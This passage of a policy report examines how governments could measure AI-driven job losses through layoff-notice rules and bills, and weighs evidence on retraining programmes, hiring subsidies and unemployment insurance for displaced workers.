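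Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) lists no action on that bill after its referral to the Senate's labour committee on 3 December 2025, although a subcommittee held the July hearing on it. The Workforce Transparency Act went to the same committee. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require private employers to report AI's effects on their workforce. In August, its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it.

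The Labor Department can set up a research hub without waiting for Congress. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended one in July 2025, and the PREPARE Act would write it into law for four years. The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, a May 2026 briefing for businesses, reports that the department was seeking voluntary agreements with technology companies and other large firms. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation was still describing what the hub could do, such as setting common standards for usage data, rather than what it had produced.

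In 2027 the Bureau of Labor Statistics will begin interviewing a new group of young Americans whom it plans to follow for decades. It is testing the questionnaire this year, so the decision about whether to include questions on AI can't wait for a new bill. If the first interviews cover how participants use AI at school and work, researchers will be able to compare that early use with participants' later careers. Otherwise, researchers will have to rely on what participants remember.

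## Whether employers can report AI job losses reliably

Linking records of AI use to employment will take statistical agencies years. A quicker approach is to have employers say, when they cut jobs, whether AI was the reason. Two American counts already rely on employers' explanations, with very different results. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, recorded 142,393 announced job cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). New York began asking about automation on its layoff notices in March 2025, and more than a year later no employer had reportedly cited automation.

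### How the two counts work

Challenger adds up the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reasons employers give. The announced cuts are plans, so a company can announce 1,000 and carry out only 700. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, advises caution partly because the count doesn't separate layoffs due soon from later ones.

The AI figure has grown 2.6-fold from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025) reported 1,170,821 total cuts for that earlier period, compared with about 680,000 now. Because the total fell, AI's share of all cuts grew faster than the AI figure itself, from under 5% to 21%. Had the total stayed the same, AI's share would be about 12%. The AI count also varies by month, with 38,579 cuts in May alone, more than a quarter of the 11-month figure. Even if employers attributed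 all these cuts correctly, they equal only about one in 400 of the jobs that Americans leave or lose over 11 months, at the usual rate of about 5.1 million a month.

New York's count comes from layoff notices that employers must file by law. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of certain closures and mass layoffs. New York's version covers employers with at least 50 employees and requires 90 days' notice. Since March 2025, the state's form has included a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and those that tick it must name the technology.

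By February 2026 New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) still reported none in May. Giella repeated the claim in December but only for the first year, so these reports don't establish that the count stayed at zero for the rest of 2026. The state posts the reason for each notice on a public dashboard. Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026), which copies those records, lists two notices from late November that cover 888 workers at a law firm and give the reason as "Other". Two records are too few to show whether any employer cited AI later in the year, but a complete check of the dashboard could.

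If each of the 162 employers had an independent 2% chance of making layoffs that automation contributed to, and all who did reported it, the chance of seeing no notice that cited automation would be about 4% (0.98¹⁶²). Either automation played a part in very few of these layoffs or some employers didn't report it.

Many layoffs also require no notice. According to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025), a mass layoff must affect at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third of the site's workforce. An employer with 1,000 people at one site could lay off 240 of them without filing. The support firm that went from 100 agents to 80 wouldn't have to file either, even if it dismissed all 20.

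### A firm that cuts 100 jobs

An honest employer may not know how many jobs AI removed. Suppose a larger support firm has 200 agents. Within a year it loses a client that supplied a quarter of its calls, adopts AI that shortens each call by a fifth, and moves a sixth of the remaining work abroad. It now needs 100 agents at home (200 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6). The number of lost jobs it blames on AI depends on the order in which it counts the causes:

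| Order of counting | Lost client | AI | Move abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, client, move abroad | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Client, AI, move abroad | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Client, move abroad, AI | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Every row adds up to 100. If AI had been the only change, the firm would have cut 40 jobs. If every change except AI had happened, it would have 125 agents instead of 100, so AI reduced employment by 25 jobs. The second calculation uses the right counterfactual, but the firm has to guess what the year would have looked like without AI.

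The causes may also depend on one another. If the client left because it had bought its own chatbot, and the overseas agents can do the work only because AI translates for them, all 100 losses are due to AI. Or AI may have let the firm cut its prices and keep a second client that would otherwise have taken a third of the remaining calls. In that case, the firm would have only about 83 agents without AI, so AI would have saved 17 jobs.

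A tick-box can't capture any of this because it records either 100 affected workers or none. And if the firm shrinks by leaving posts unfilled, which is how most of the employment gap for young workers opened, it has no layoffs to report.

### What employers gain from each answer

Employers have reasons to explain the same job cuts differently to different people. Telling investors that AI has made 100 jobs unnecessary suggests higher profits, while admitting that a big client has left suggests trouble. But telling workers or a state government that AI took the jobs invites anger and perhaps new regulation.

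In 2024, the delivery company UPS gave conflicting accounts of whether AI contributed to its layoffs. Fortune's *How many workers laid off because of AI* (2024) reports that UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, said new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly linked AI to the layoffs.

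When New York announced its new question, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' reluctance to admit AI job cuts as an obstacle. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley have all discussed adopting AI, and that none cited automation in the notices they filed in the first year. They may have answered truthfully, since a company can adopt AI and lay people off for other reasons. Still, New York's count probably misses some cuts caused by AI, and Challenger's probably includes some with other causes.

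### What the laws require

New York added a checkbox about AI and automation to its WARN form without changing its WARN statute. National Law Review notes that employers may therefore wonder whether answering is optional, what counts as automation, and whether AI must be the only reason for the layoffs or just one of them. Gutstein and Uddin describe the checkbox as mandatory. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

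Two other states have since put the question into law, and New York's legislature has passed a much broader bill:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's WARN form | Employers with at least 50 employees | Whether automation contributed, and which technology | 90 days before a layoff, since March 2025 | None in the statute for the automation question |
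| California's SB 951 | Employers with at least 75 people at a site | Number, occupation and location of jobs lost substantially to AI or other automation, the tasks it will do, and the type of system | 60 days before a layoff | Existing fine of up to $500 a day for failing to give notice |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Employers that file a federal WARN notice | Whether the layoffs relate to AI or another technological change | 60 days before a layoff, since October 2026 | No separate penalty that legal summaries mention |
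| New York's AI Labor Information Act (passed by the legislature) | Public companies, and businesses with more than 50 employees | Jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI, and posts left unfilled | Every year | $500 a day for failing to report |

California's governor signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026. It applies to closures, long-distance relocations, and layoffs of at least 50 people within 30 days, when they are caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), doesn't define "substantial", so an employer in the example above could reasonably argue either way about 25 jobs out of 100. The text sets no start date. California laws normally take effect the following January, though Giella gives July 2027.

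Earlier drafts would have required employers to notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). One version applied only if AI was "directly and primarily" the reason, and a later one only if AI was the whole reason, which almost any employer could have denied. Legislators eventually dropped the notice. Instead, the state's employment department must report on AI and hiring by January 2028, and may recommend how such a notice could work. Dropping the notice is a serious loss because the best evidence of harm is in hiring, but none of the drafts had solved how to prove that AI was the cause.

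Connecticut's test is much looser. Employers must disclose whether layoffs "are related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change", as quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The support firm would have to say yes, but so would a firm whose layoffs were related to replacing its old phone system. Unless the state asks employers which technology they mean, it will learn little about AI in particular from their answers.

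New York's AI Labor Information Act is the only one of these measures that would count unfilled posts and jobs that AI creates. The state would publish yearly totals by industry, region and business size, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that the bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision as of 4 September. Nobody should treat it as law without confirmation that she has signed it.

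Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. The bill would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would compile a public report. Giella's account of the bill doesn't mention a reporting interval or penalty. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

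GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, assessed this bill and five others in *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. It found that they mostly aim to improve data and support training. It questioned whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to lose their jobs, and doubted that the training and support could expand fast enough if AI's effects came quickly. GovAI called the bills first steps and recommended stronger unemployment insurance, labour policies that can expand as AI's effects grow, and plans for drastic change.

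### The case for compulsory reports

The main advantage of a layoff notice is speed. When an employer files one 60 days before a layoff, the state learns of the job losses about eight months before they would appear in the most complete job count. The notice also names the employer and the site, so local job centres can offer help before anyone is out of work. California employers that choose to coordinate this help must arrange it within 30 days of the notice.

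But ordinary WARN notices already do most of this without any questions about AI. The new questions are worth adding only if knowing the cause changes what someone does, as it can for workers. Support agents who learn that their employer is closing an office may look for the same job elsewhere. If they learn instead that AI will handle billing calls, they have reason to wonder whether other employers will soon do the same, and might choose different training. SB 951's requirement to list the tasks that AI will take over is therefore more useful to workers than a tick-box.

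Reports could also help legislators. Policymakers lack reliable data on when, where and how AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes, according to an analysis of an earlier draft of SB 951 written for the California State Assembly. Compulsory reporting requires answers from the companies that cut the most jobs, which could opt out of a voluntary system.

### Unreliable answers, cost and evasion

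George Borrello, a Republican state senator in New York, raised the main objection to the AI Labor Information Act when he asked during the debate whether it would count if a business used ChatGPT to write an advertisement instead of hiring someone. Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reports that he called the bill onerous and said the Labor Department could survey employers instead. His concern is reasonable for the annual report, because a company with 60 employees would have to estimate hours lost and gained because of AI, and two careful managers could produce very different figures.

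As the Post-Journal describes it, the fine applies to companies that don't submit a report. It would come to $182,500 over a year, which is enough to make most companies submit one. But a company that wrongly reported zero AI job losses on time would avoid the fine, so every company could report and the data could still be unreliable.

The cost to government is modest. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) estimated that an earlier, broader draft of the bill would cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run. The cost to employers is harder to judge, but it should be small where they already have to file a notice.

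Employers can easily evade California's thresholds by spreading out layoffs. If the support firm dismisses 40 agents in January, 40 in March and 20 in May, it never reaches 50 in 30 days, so no mass layoff has occurred under the state's definition. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that SB 951 left the coverage thresholds unchanged. A separate New York proposal, the automation displacement protection act, would close this gap by adding up losses over 12 months.

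That proposal would also give affected workers 90 days of continued work or pay, or a place in retraining, and would fine employers up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. These terms would help workers whose employers admit to using AI, but they would also give every employer a strong reason to blame layoffs on something else, which would probably make their reports less reliable. This is another argument for cause-neutral support, because employers have less to gain by hiding AI's role if laid-off workers get the same help whatever the reason.

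### Making the reports useful

Employers can report what happened more reliably than why. The support firm knows when it began using AI, which tasks the AI does, how many agents it had before and after, and how many it hired in each of the past two years. It also knows that it lost a client and moved work abroad. If employers reported these facts on a form that let them list several reasons for job losses, researchers could compare the answers with similar firms' records. A question about hiring would also reveal some of the jobs that firms have stopped filling, but only at firms required to file.

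States should also audit a random sample of notices, including those that don't mention AI. Auditors could compare each notice with the employer's software contracts, internal staffing plans and statements to investors. Suppose a state receives 1,000 notices, of which 20 cite AI. It audits 100 of the other 980 and finds 15 where the employer's own plans listed AI as a reason for the cuts. The state can estimate that about 147 notices left AI out (980 × 0.15), with a margin of error of roughly 70 either way. If the original 20 were correct, about 170 notices in total should have cited AI.

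Such an audit would test whether employers report what they believe, not whether their beliefs are correct. The support firm might attribute 40 job losses to AI in its plans when a better estimate would be 25. Estimating AI's actual effect would still require linked records and a comparison group. But the audit would show how far to trust the notices, and employers who know they might be audited should report more carefully.

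Connecticut's new law offers an easier way to test whether the wording affects employers' answers. Some large companies will announce a single round of layoffs in both Connecticut and New York, and will have to answer a differently worded question about AI in each state. If they often say yes in Connecticut and no in New York, the wording is causing much of the difference, and neither state's total should trigger a policy.

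## Whether retraining works

Governments usually offer laid-off workers training for another job, whatever reason the employer gives for the layoff. In the United States, a national trial found no clear gain in earnings from government-funded courses, but smaller trials of courses that non-profits designed with employers in one industry found large gains that lasted for years.

### The national trial

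The main American system of public training dates from the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998, which Congress replaced in 2014 with a similar law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). Its job centres give everyone basic help, such as job listings. Some people also get individual help from staff, and some of them get money for a course.

The best test of this system is the "Gold Standard" evaluation, which the Labor Department launched in 2008. Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* gives the results. Researchers picked 28 local areas at random and enrolled more than 35,000 jobseekers, most of them in 2012. They then assigned each person at random to one of three groups:

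| What the group could get | Share who took any training within 30 months | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Basic help, staff help and funded training | 50% | No significant difference from the group without funded training |
| Basic help and staff help | 41% | $3,300–7,100 more than the group with basic help only |
| Basic help only | 34% | |

The trial was a weak test of training because many people without its funding trained anyway, at their own expense or with other grants. Suppose a course raises earnings by $4,000 a year. If funding leads only nine more people in every hundred to take one, average earnings in the two groups will differ by $360, which is hard to detect because people's pay ordinarily varies so much.

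Mathematica therefore calls the result on training inconclusive. Still, the typical trainee finished about eight months into the study, and the group with funded training was still not ahead by the end. Only 41% of those in that group who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it, and about one in five trainees dropped out. The study also took place at a difficult time, since unemployment averaged about 8% in 2012 and funding for the programmes was at its lowest in over a decade.

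Staff help did much better. People who could get it received, on average, only 27 more minutes of individual attention than people with basic help, though they also took more skills assessments and workshops. They earned $3,300 (7%) more over three years according to government records, or $7,100 (20%) more over 30 months according to their survey answers. The lower figure is more reliable because the records cover everyone in the trial and don't depend on memory. Even that figure implies a net benefit to society of about $3,000 per person.

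### Courses built with employers

In a sector programme, a non-profit finds out which jobs employers in a growing industry need to fill, trains people for those jobs and helps to place them. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomised evaluations of such programmes, with 6,465 participants in total. Three of the four followed people for at least five years:

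| Programme | Training | Earnings gain over the control group | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma) | 2–32 weeks, for jobs in IT, health care, manufacturing, transport or environmental clean-up | 12% after six to seven years | $4,459–7,527 |
| Year Up (ages 18–24) | Six months of classes, then a six-month internship | 34% in year 5 | $23,135 |
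| Project Quest (San Antonio) | One to three years at a community college, for jobs in health care | 15% in year 11 | About $10,500, plus the colleges' own costs |

WorkAdvance's results differ from the national trial's partly for statistical reasons. *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019) reports that WorkAdvance enrolled 2,564 people. The program raised the share who received any education or training by 21 to 27 percentage points. The national trial raised it by nine, so a benefit of the same size would have been much harder to detect there.

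The programmes also differ, starting with whom they accept. WorkAdvance providers set minimum maths and reading levels between sixth and tenth grade, and one also required a high school diploma. Applicants had to turn up for interviews too, which probably put off the less committed. The researchers assigned places at random only after this screening, so the screening doesn't make the comparison unfair. But the results apply only to people who pass it, and a government that enrolled everyone should expect smaller gains.

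Trainees also earned credentials that employers in the industry recognised. At Per Scholas, the WorkAdvance provider that trained people for IT jobs, the programme raised the share with a relevant credential from 8% to 54%. In the national trial, access to funded training raised the share with any training credential from 24% to 29%.

Beyond the course itself, staff taught interview and workplace skills, vouched for graduates to employers who might otherwise have ignored them, and stayed in touch after they started work. This support may not be enough without training. Two WorkAdvance providers began by placing people in jobs immediately and later switched to training them first, and Katz and colleagues see suggestive evidence in the results that the training mattered.

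The gains came mostly from better-paid jobs. By the fifth and sixth years, WorkAdvance participants were no more likely to be employed than the control group, but more of them earned over $30,000. This is encouraging for displaced workers, whose lasting loss is often lower pay. However, most participants had low incomes and no degree, and many were out of work when they applied, so their circumstances were very different from those of a 55-year-old secretary who has just lost a job after 20 years.

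A retraining programme can also fail even when it follows a model that worked elsewhere. Per Scholas raised its trainees' earnings by $28,661 over five years, at a cost of $4,459 per trainee. St. Nick's Alliance, which used the same model to train people for environmental clean-up jobs, had little effect on earnings, and its benefits did not cover its costs.

### Why studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance disagree

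Trade Adjustment Assistance, for workers who lose their jobs to imports, is the closest American precedent for a programme aimed at AI. It pays for up to three years of training, extends unemployment benefits for people who train, and offers a wage supplement to older workers. Between 2001 and 2016, the median recipient got about $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year in extended benefits.

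*The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) compared participants, most of whom lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, with similar people who claimed unemployment insurance but weren't eligible for the programme. In the fourth year, participants earned $3,300 less than those claimants, and about the same as claimants who had used up their benefits. The paper put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, mainly because participants earned so little while in the programme, where they spent an average of 80 weeks. That figure leaves out any benefit from making free trade politically easier.

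Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) found a much more favourable result, using records of about 300,000 workers. Labor Department investigators decide whether imports or offshoring caused the layoffs at a plant, and some approve far more cases than others. The department assigns cases mainly by workload, so two similar groups of workers from the same industry can get different answers by luck. Workers whose plants won approval by such luck gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but were about $50,000 ahead after ten years. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. A later version of the paper (2022) gives the same total.

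The comparison groups are the most likely reason for the disagreement. D'Amico and Schochet matched people on age, education, past pay and much else, but couldn't match them on anything missing from their data. If people who expected to find work easily skipped the programme, participants would have done worse than the comparison group even if the training was good. Hyman's data show how much this can matter. A simple comparison suggests that approval lowered annual earnings by $964, but the estimate becomes strongly positive when Hyman relies only on the chance assignment of cases to investigators.

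The recession of 2008–09 also matters, because about half of the trainees in the earlier evaluation finished after it began, when many people in the comparison group were already back at work. D'Amico and Schochet also suggest that four years may have been too short to see the benefits. That is less convincing, because the gains Hyman found appear soon after training ends and then shrink.

Hyman's $50,000 estimate is also questionable. It is an average over workers whose plants won approval, and Hyman cites an estimate that only 25–45% of eligible workers take part. If only participants benefited, they must have gained an average of at least $111,000 over ten years, or about 40% of their former pay every year. Hyman treats low participation as a reason to think the true benefit is larger, but it could equally mean that the estimate is too high. Even if the $50,000 is correct, Hyman puts the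 return to society at only 0% to 9.1% a year, depending on how much harm is done by the taxes that fund the programme.

The annual gain disappears by the tenth year, except among workers from states where training lasted longer. Hyman suspects that short vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date. But D'Amico and Schochet found no link between the length of training and later success, and WorkAdvance's gains have lasted long after its short courses ended. The content of a course may matter more than its length.

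### Workers from jobs exposed to AI

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who received WIOA-funded training from 2012 to 2024 with similar people who got job-search help but no training. For people from occupations highly exposed to AI, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. These occupations included customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

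Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to moves into less exposed work. In the August 2025 version of their paper, which has data up to 2023, they estimate that trainees from exposed jobs, such as customer support, gained about $1,470 a quarter on average, while those who trained for another job that AI could also do much of gained about $1,040, or 29% less.

These figures probably overstate the benefits of training. The August version uses only about 108,000 of the 1.67 million periods of training in its records. Only 22% of the records list the person's occupations, and Hyman and colleagues kept only people with earnings in each of the three quarters before and the three quarters after the programme. They therefore left out everyone who trained and then found no work, and they couldn't see whether the gains lasted beyond nine months. Caseworkers also help decide who trains, and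 may choose people with better prospects. The August version finds the gains mostly in the years when employers most needed staff, and American hiring has since slowed.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the same system. Many trainees went back to their former field, and few moved up to more skilled work. The paper attributes most successes to higher wages, which may only reflect recovery from an unusually bad period. Suppose someone loses a $20-an-hour job, takes one at $12, enrols in a course and then finds work at $18. Their pay has risen 50% since enrolment, but it might have risen as much without the course. Hyman and colleagues try to correct for this by matching trainees with similar people who didn't train, but only random assignment would fully solve the problem.

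### People nobody has hired yet

Most of this evidence is about people who have already had jobs. Graduates looking for their first job have suffered most from the fall in junior hiring, and they may have the right skills but still find that no employer will hire a beginner.

Employers may reasonably avoid hiring beginners even when training them would benefit the economy. Suppose a beginner costs $50,000 in the first year and does work worth $40,000, but will later do work worth $16,000 more than their pay. If a rival has an even chance of hiring the beginner away, the firm can expect to get back only $8,000 of the $10,000 it loses in the first year, so it doesn't hire. Economists call this the poaching problem. AI could make it worse by taking over the simple tasks that let beginners cover part of what they cost.

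Year Up comes closest to a tested answer. Its interns work for six months in entry-level positions, often at large companies, so employers can judge them before hiring. In a trial, participants were more likely than the control group to be employed in the second year. That advantage had faded by the third year, but they still earned 34% more in the fifth. However, participants enrolled well before ChatGPT appeared, and Year Up concentrates on IT, business and finance, where AI may now be reducing the need for beginners.

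Apprenticeships combine a paid job with training. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* finds that employer-led programmes, and apprenticeships in particular, had the strongest association with success. But employers choose their apprentices, so some would have done well anyway. In the Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets*, Will Raderman of the Searchlight Institute supports more apprenticeships but warns that they are expensive and don't suit every worker or industry. They also need an employer with a vacancy, which many graduates can't find.

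A government could instead pay employers to hire beginners. In the example above, a little over $2,000 would change the firm's decision. But other firms would collect the money for people they were going to hire anyway. If a $5,000 subsidy raises the number of beginners hired from 80 to 100, the government pays $500,000 for 20 extra jobs, or $25,000 each.

The Targeted Jobs Tax Credit, which began in the late 1970s, paid American employers to hire people from disadvantaged groups, including young people. In *Does the Targeted Jobs Tax Credit Create Jobs at Subsidized Firms?*, Bishop and Montgomery (1993) estimated that at least 70% of the credits went to hires that employers would have made anyway. At that rate, a subsidy of $5,000 per hire costs at least about $16,700 for each extra hire.

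Better design can reduce the waste. Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits*, found that a French subsidy raised employment during the 2008–09 recession, largely because it was temporary and unexpected and covered low-wage jobs whose pay couldn't easily adjust. They estimate that a permanent subsidy would cost much more for each job it created. That higher cost is a problem if AI permanently reduces junior hiring. A government could pay only for hires above a firm's usual number, but then a firm that kept hiring beginners while its rivals stopped would get nothing.

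### Sweden's experience with adult study

Sweden has tried adult education on a scale that the United States has not. From 1997 to 2002, its Knowledge Lift programme offered upper-secondary courses to adults with little schooling, and unemployed students could receive a grant equal to their unemployment benefit. More than a tenth of the labour force took part. *The Knowledge Lift* (Albrecht, van den Berg and Vroman, 2005) found that the programme raised employment among young men but had no clear effect on average income.

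Sweden showed that a rich country can get very large numbers of adults to study if it supports them while they do. The results may have been disappointing because the courses offered general schooling rather than preparation for particular jobs. Sweden now also pays people in mid-career up to 80% of their salary, subject to a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. The first students began in 2023, so it is too early to know how the scheme affects their long-run earnings.

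### Whether good programmes can grow fast enough

The American records cover 1.67 million periods of training over 12 years, or about 140,000 a year. Manning and Aguirre counted 6.1 million workers who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. If one in ten of them lost their jobs in one year, 610,000 people would need help, more than four times the number who now train each year.

Money would not be the main obstacle. Training 610,000 people would cost $2.7–4.6 billion at WorkAdvance's cost per person, or about $14 billion at Year Up's. Either amount is small for a federal government that spends trillions, though large compared with the roughly $2 billion that the two main WIOA programmes for adults received in 2015, about $300 for each person they served.

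Finding enough capable staff and willing employers would be harder. WorkAdvance is somewhat encouraging, because two of its four providers built essentially new programmes for the trial and both produced benefits that exceeded their costs. But the programmes were small, and a provider that places 200 people a year with employers it knows well may not be able to place 5,000.

When a programme grows, its trainees' gains can also come at other people's expense. If it trains 1,000 IT technicians in a city with 300 openings, most of them will compete for the same jobs. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which Crépon and colleagues varied how many young jobseekers in each area got help with their search. Where unemployment was high, much of the benefit came at the expense of other jobseekers, but where it was low there was little sign of this. The American national trial took place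 when unemployment was high, so some of the apparent benefit of staff help may also have come at other jobseekers' expense.

Katz and colleagues reply that sector programmes train people for jobs that employers struggle to fill, and that anyone who loses out on one of these jobs usually has good alternatives. This argument is reasonable when a few industries are shrinking and others need staff, but it would be much less reasonable if AI reduced hiring across most office work at once.

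### Training for jobs that AI may take next

From 2001 to 2007, people on Trade Adjustment Assistance most often trained as computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants and nursing aides. The first three now look like poor choices, but few people could have known that then. Today's trainees face the same risk, and AI may change their new jobs faster than computers changed those three.

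But a course can be worthwhile without leading to a lifelong career, as long as it pays for itself before the job disappears. If the gains arrive evenly once training ends, Per Scholas recovers its cost in about the second year, Year Up in about the fourth, and Project Quest in about the ninth. A short course for a job that employers need to fill now is therefore a fairly safe investment, even if AI takes over the job in five years. A three-year course is riskier, although evidence from Trade Adjustment Assistance suggests that the gains from longer training may last longer if the job survives.

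Providers can also change what they teach. Per Scholas moved from computer repair in the early 2000s to a wider range of IT skills in the 2010s and produced large gains both times. Raderman argues that Congress should fund many kinds of training and make it easy to move money from those that fail to those that work. In the United States, dozens of separate programmes with rigid budgets make moving money difficult.

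These replies assume that enough other jobs remain. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, pay outside office work rises, so retraining an office worker as an electrician would still make sense. But if machines could soon do nearly every job more cheaply than people, as in Korinek and Suh's faster scenario, no retraining course would protect a worker's wages for long, and governments would do better to spend the money on income support.

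### A trial that would settle more of this

A useful trial would enrol people who had lost jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as clerks and customer-support agents. Everyone would get one-on-one help from staff, since the evidence for it is already good. A lottery would then offer some people a short sector-based course, some a course of a year or more, and some the cost of the short course in cash. The cash group matters because training should help people more than giving them the money would.

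The trial must avoid the weakness of the national one, in which the groups' training rates were too similar. Suppose a course raises pay by $2,000 a year and annual earnings have a standard deviation of about $20,000. The trial would need about 194,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect if offering the course raised the share who trained by nine percentage points, but only about 4,400 if it raised that share by 60 points. Researchers could get closer to 60 points by enrolling only people who want a course and can't afford one.

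They should also vary the number of course places from town to town, as in the French experiment, and track jobseekers who were never offered a course. If trainees did well but total employment and pay in the towns with more places did not improve, the courses would only have changed who got the jobs. Five years of earnings records would show whether the gains last, and whether they fade faster in occupations where AI use has grown most.

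Young people who have never had a job need a separate trial. The government could subsidise six-month internships for beginners and choose employers by lottery from those that apply. Comparing how many people under 25 the winning and losing firms hired in total, not just as interns, would show how many of the subsidised jobs were new.

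## How to replace lost wages

Even a good training course takes months to raise anyone's pay, and people who lose a job need money in the meantime. In the United States, most of that money comes from unemployment insurance, which replaces part of their wages while they are out of work. Governments can also top up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job, or pay workers for hours their employer has cut so that they keep their jobs.

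### Who gets unemployment insurance

States run unemployment insurance under federal rules and finance it mainly through payroll taxes on employers. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, workers qualify if they lose a job through no fault of their own, have earned enough over a set period, generally 12 months, and are actively looking for work. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12, while Massachusetts goes up to 30.

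The weekly payment is typically about half the former wage, up to a cap that each state sets. If the cap is $400, a support agent who earned $800 a week gets half of it back, but a software developer who earned $2,000 gets only a fifth. In some states, including Florida and Arizona, benefits replace less than 15% of average weekly wages, according to Equitable Growth. Low caps would therefore matter more if AI displaced programmers and analysts than they did when factories closed, though better-paid workers also tend to have more savings.

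Equitable Growth cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for unemployment benefits, and blames confusing rules and complicated forms. Employers also have a reason to contest claims, because their tax rate generally rises when former staff collect benefits. Shrinking by not hiring does not raise their rate in this way.

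Unemployment insurance, the main programme for people without work, pays nothing to people who have never had a job, including graduates looking for their first, because it bases benefits on past wages. Most self-employed people get nothing either, since no employer pays the tax for them. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* counts 16.5 million self-employed Americans in 2025 and about 1.2 million people who earned a bachelor's degree in 2024.

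Congress temporarily extended unemployment benefits to self-employed and gig workers in 2020, and the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88%. The share reached 90% in California but only 25% in Florida, which Equitable Growth attributes largely to the short duration of Florida's benefits. The expansion also showed that claims are hard to check when no employer can confirm them. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud across the pandemic unemployment programmes totalled $100 billion to $135 billion.

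### What longer benefits do

The clearest benefit of longer payments is that people don't have to cut their spending as sharply. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment*, used anonymised bank records to track people's spending while they were unemployed. Spending fell by about 6% when people lost their jobs, then by about another 12% when their benefits ran out, even though they could have known the date in advance. Ganong and Noel conclude that paying benefits for longer protects spending about four times as effectively as raising the weekly amount.

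Longer benefits also keep some people out of work for longer. Johnston and Mas (2018), in *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply*, studied Missouri, which abruptly cut benefits by 16 weeks in 2011. They compared people who claimed just before and just after the change, and found that each week of lost benefits shortened time out of work by about a quarter of a week. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2012) found a smaller effect in Germany, where the length of benefits depends on a claimant's exact age. There, an extra month of benefits added only a few days out of work. Katz and Meyer's estimate, which Gramm and Solon cite to argue against longer benefits, falls between the two.

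These results imply that 26 more weeks of benefits would keep the average claimant out of work for perhaps three to seven weeks longer. That increase matters, but not all of it comes from people turning down jobs. Farber and Valletta (2015) found that the American extensions after 2008 lengthened unemployment mainly because fewer people gave up looking for work.

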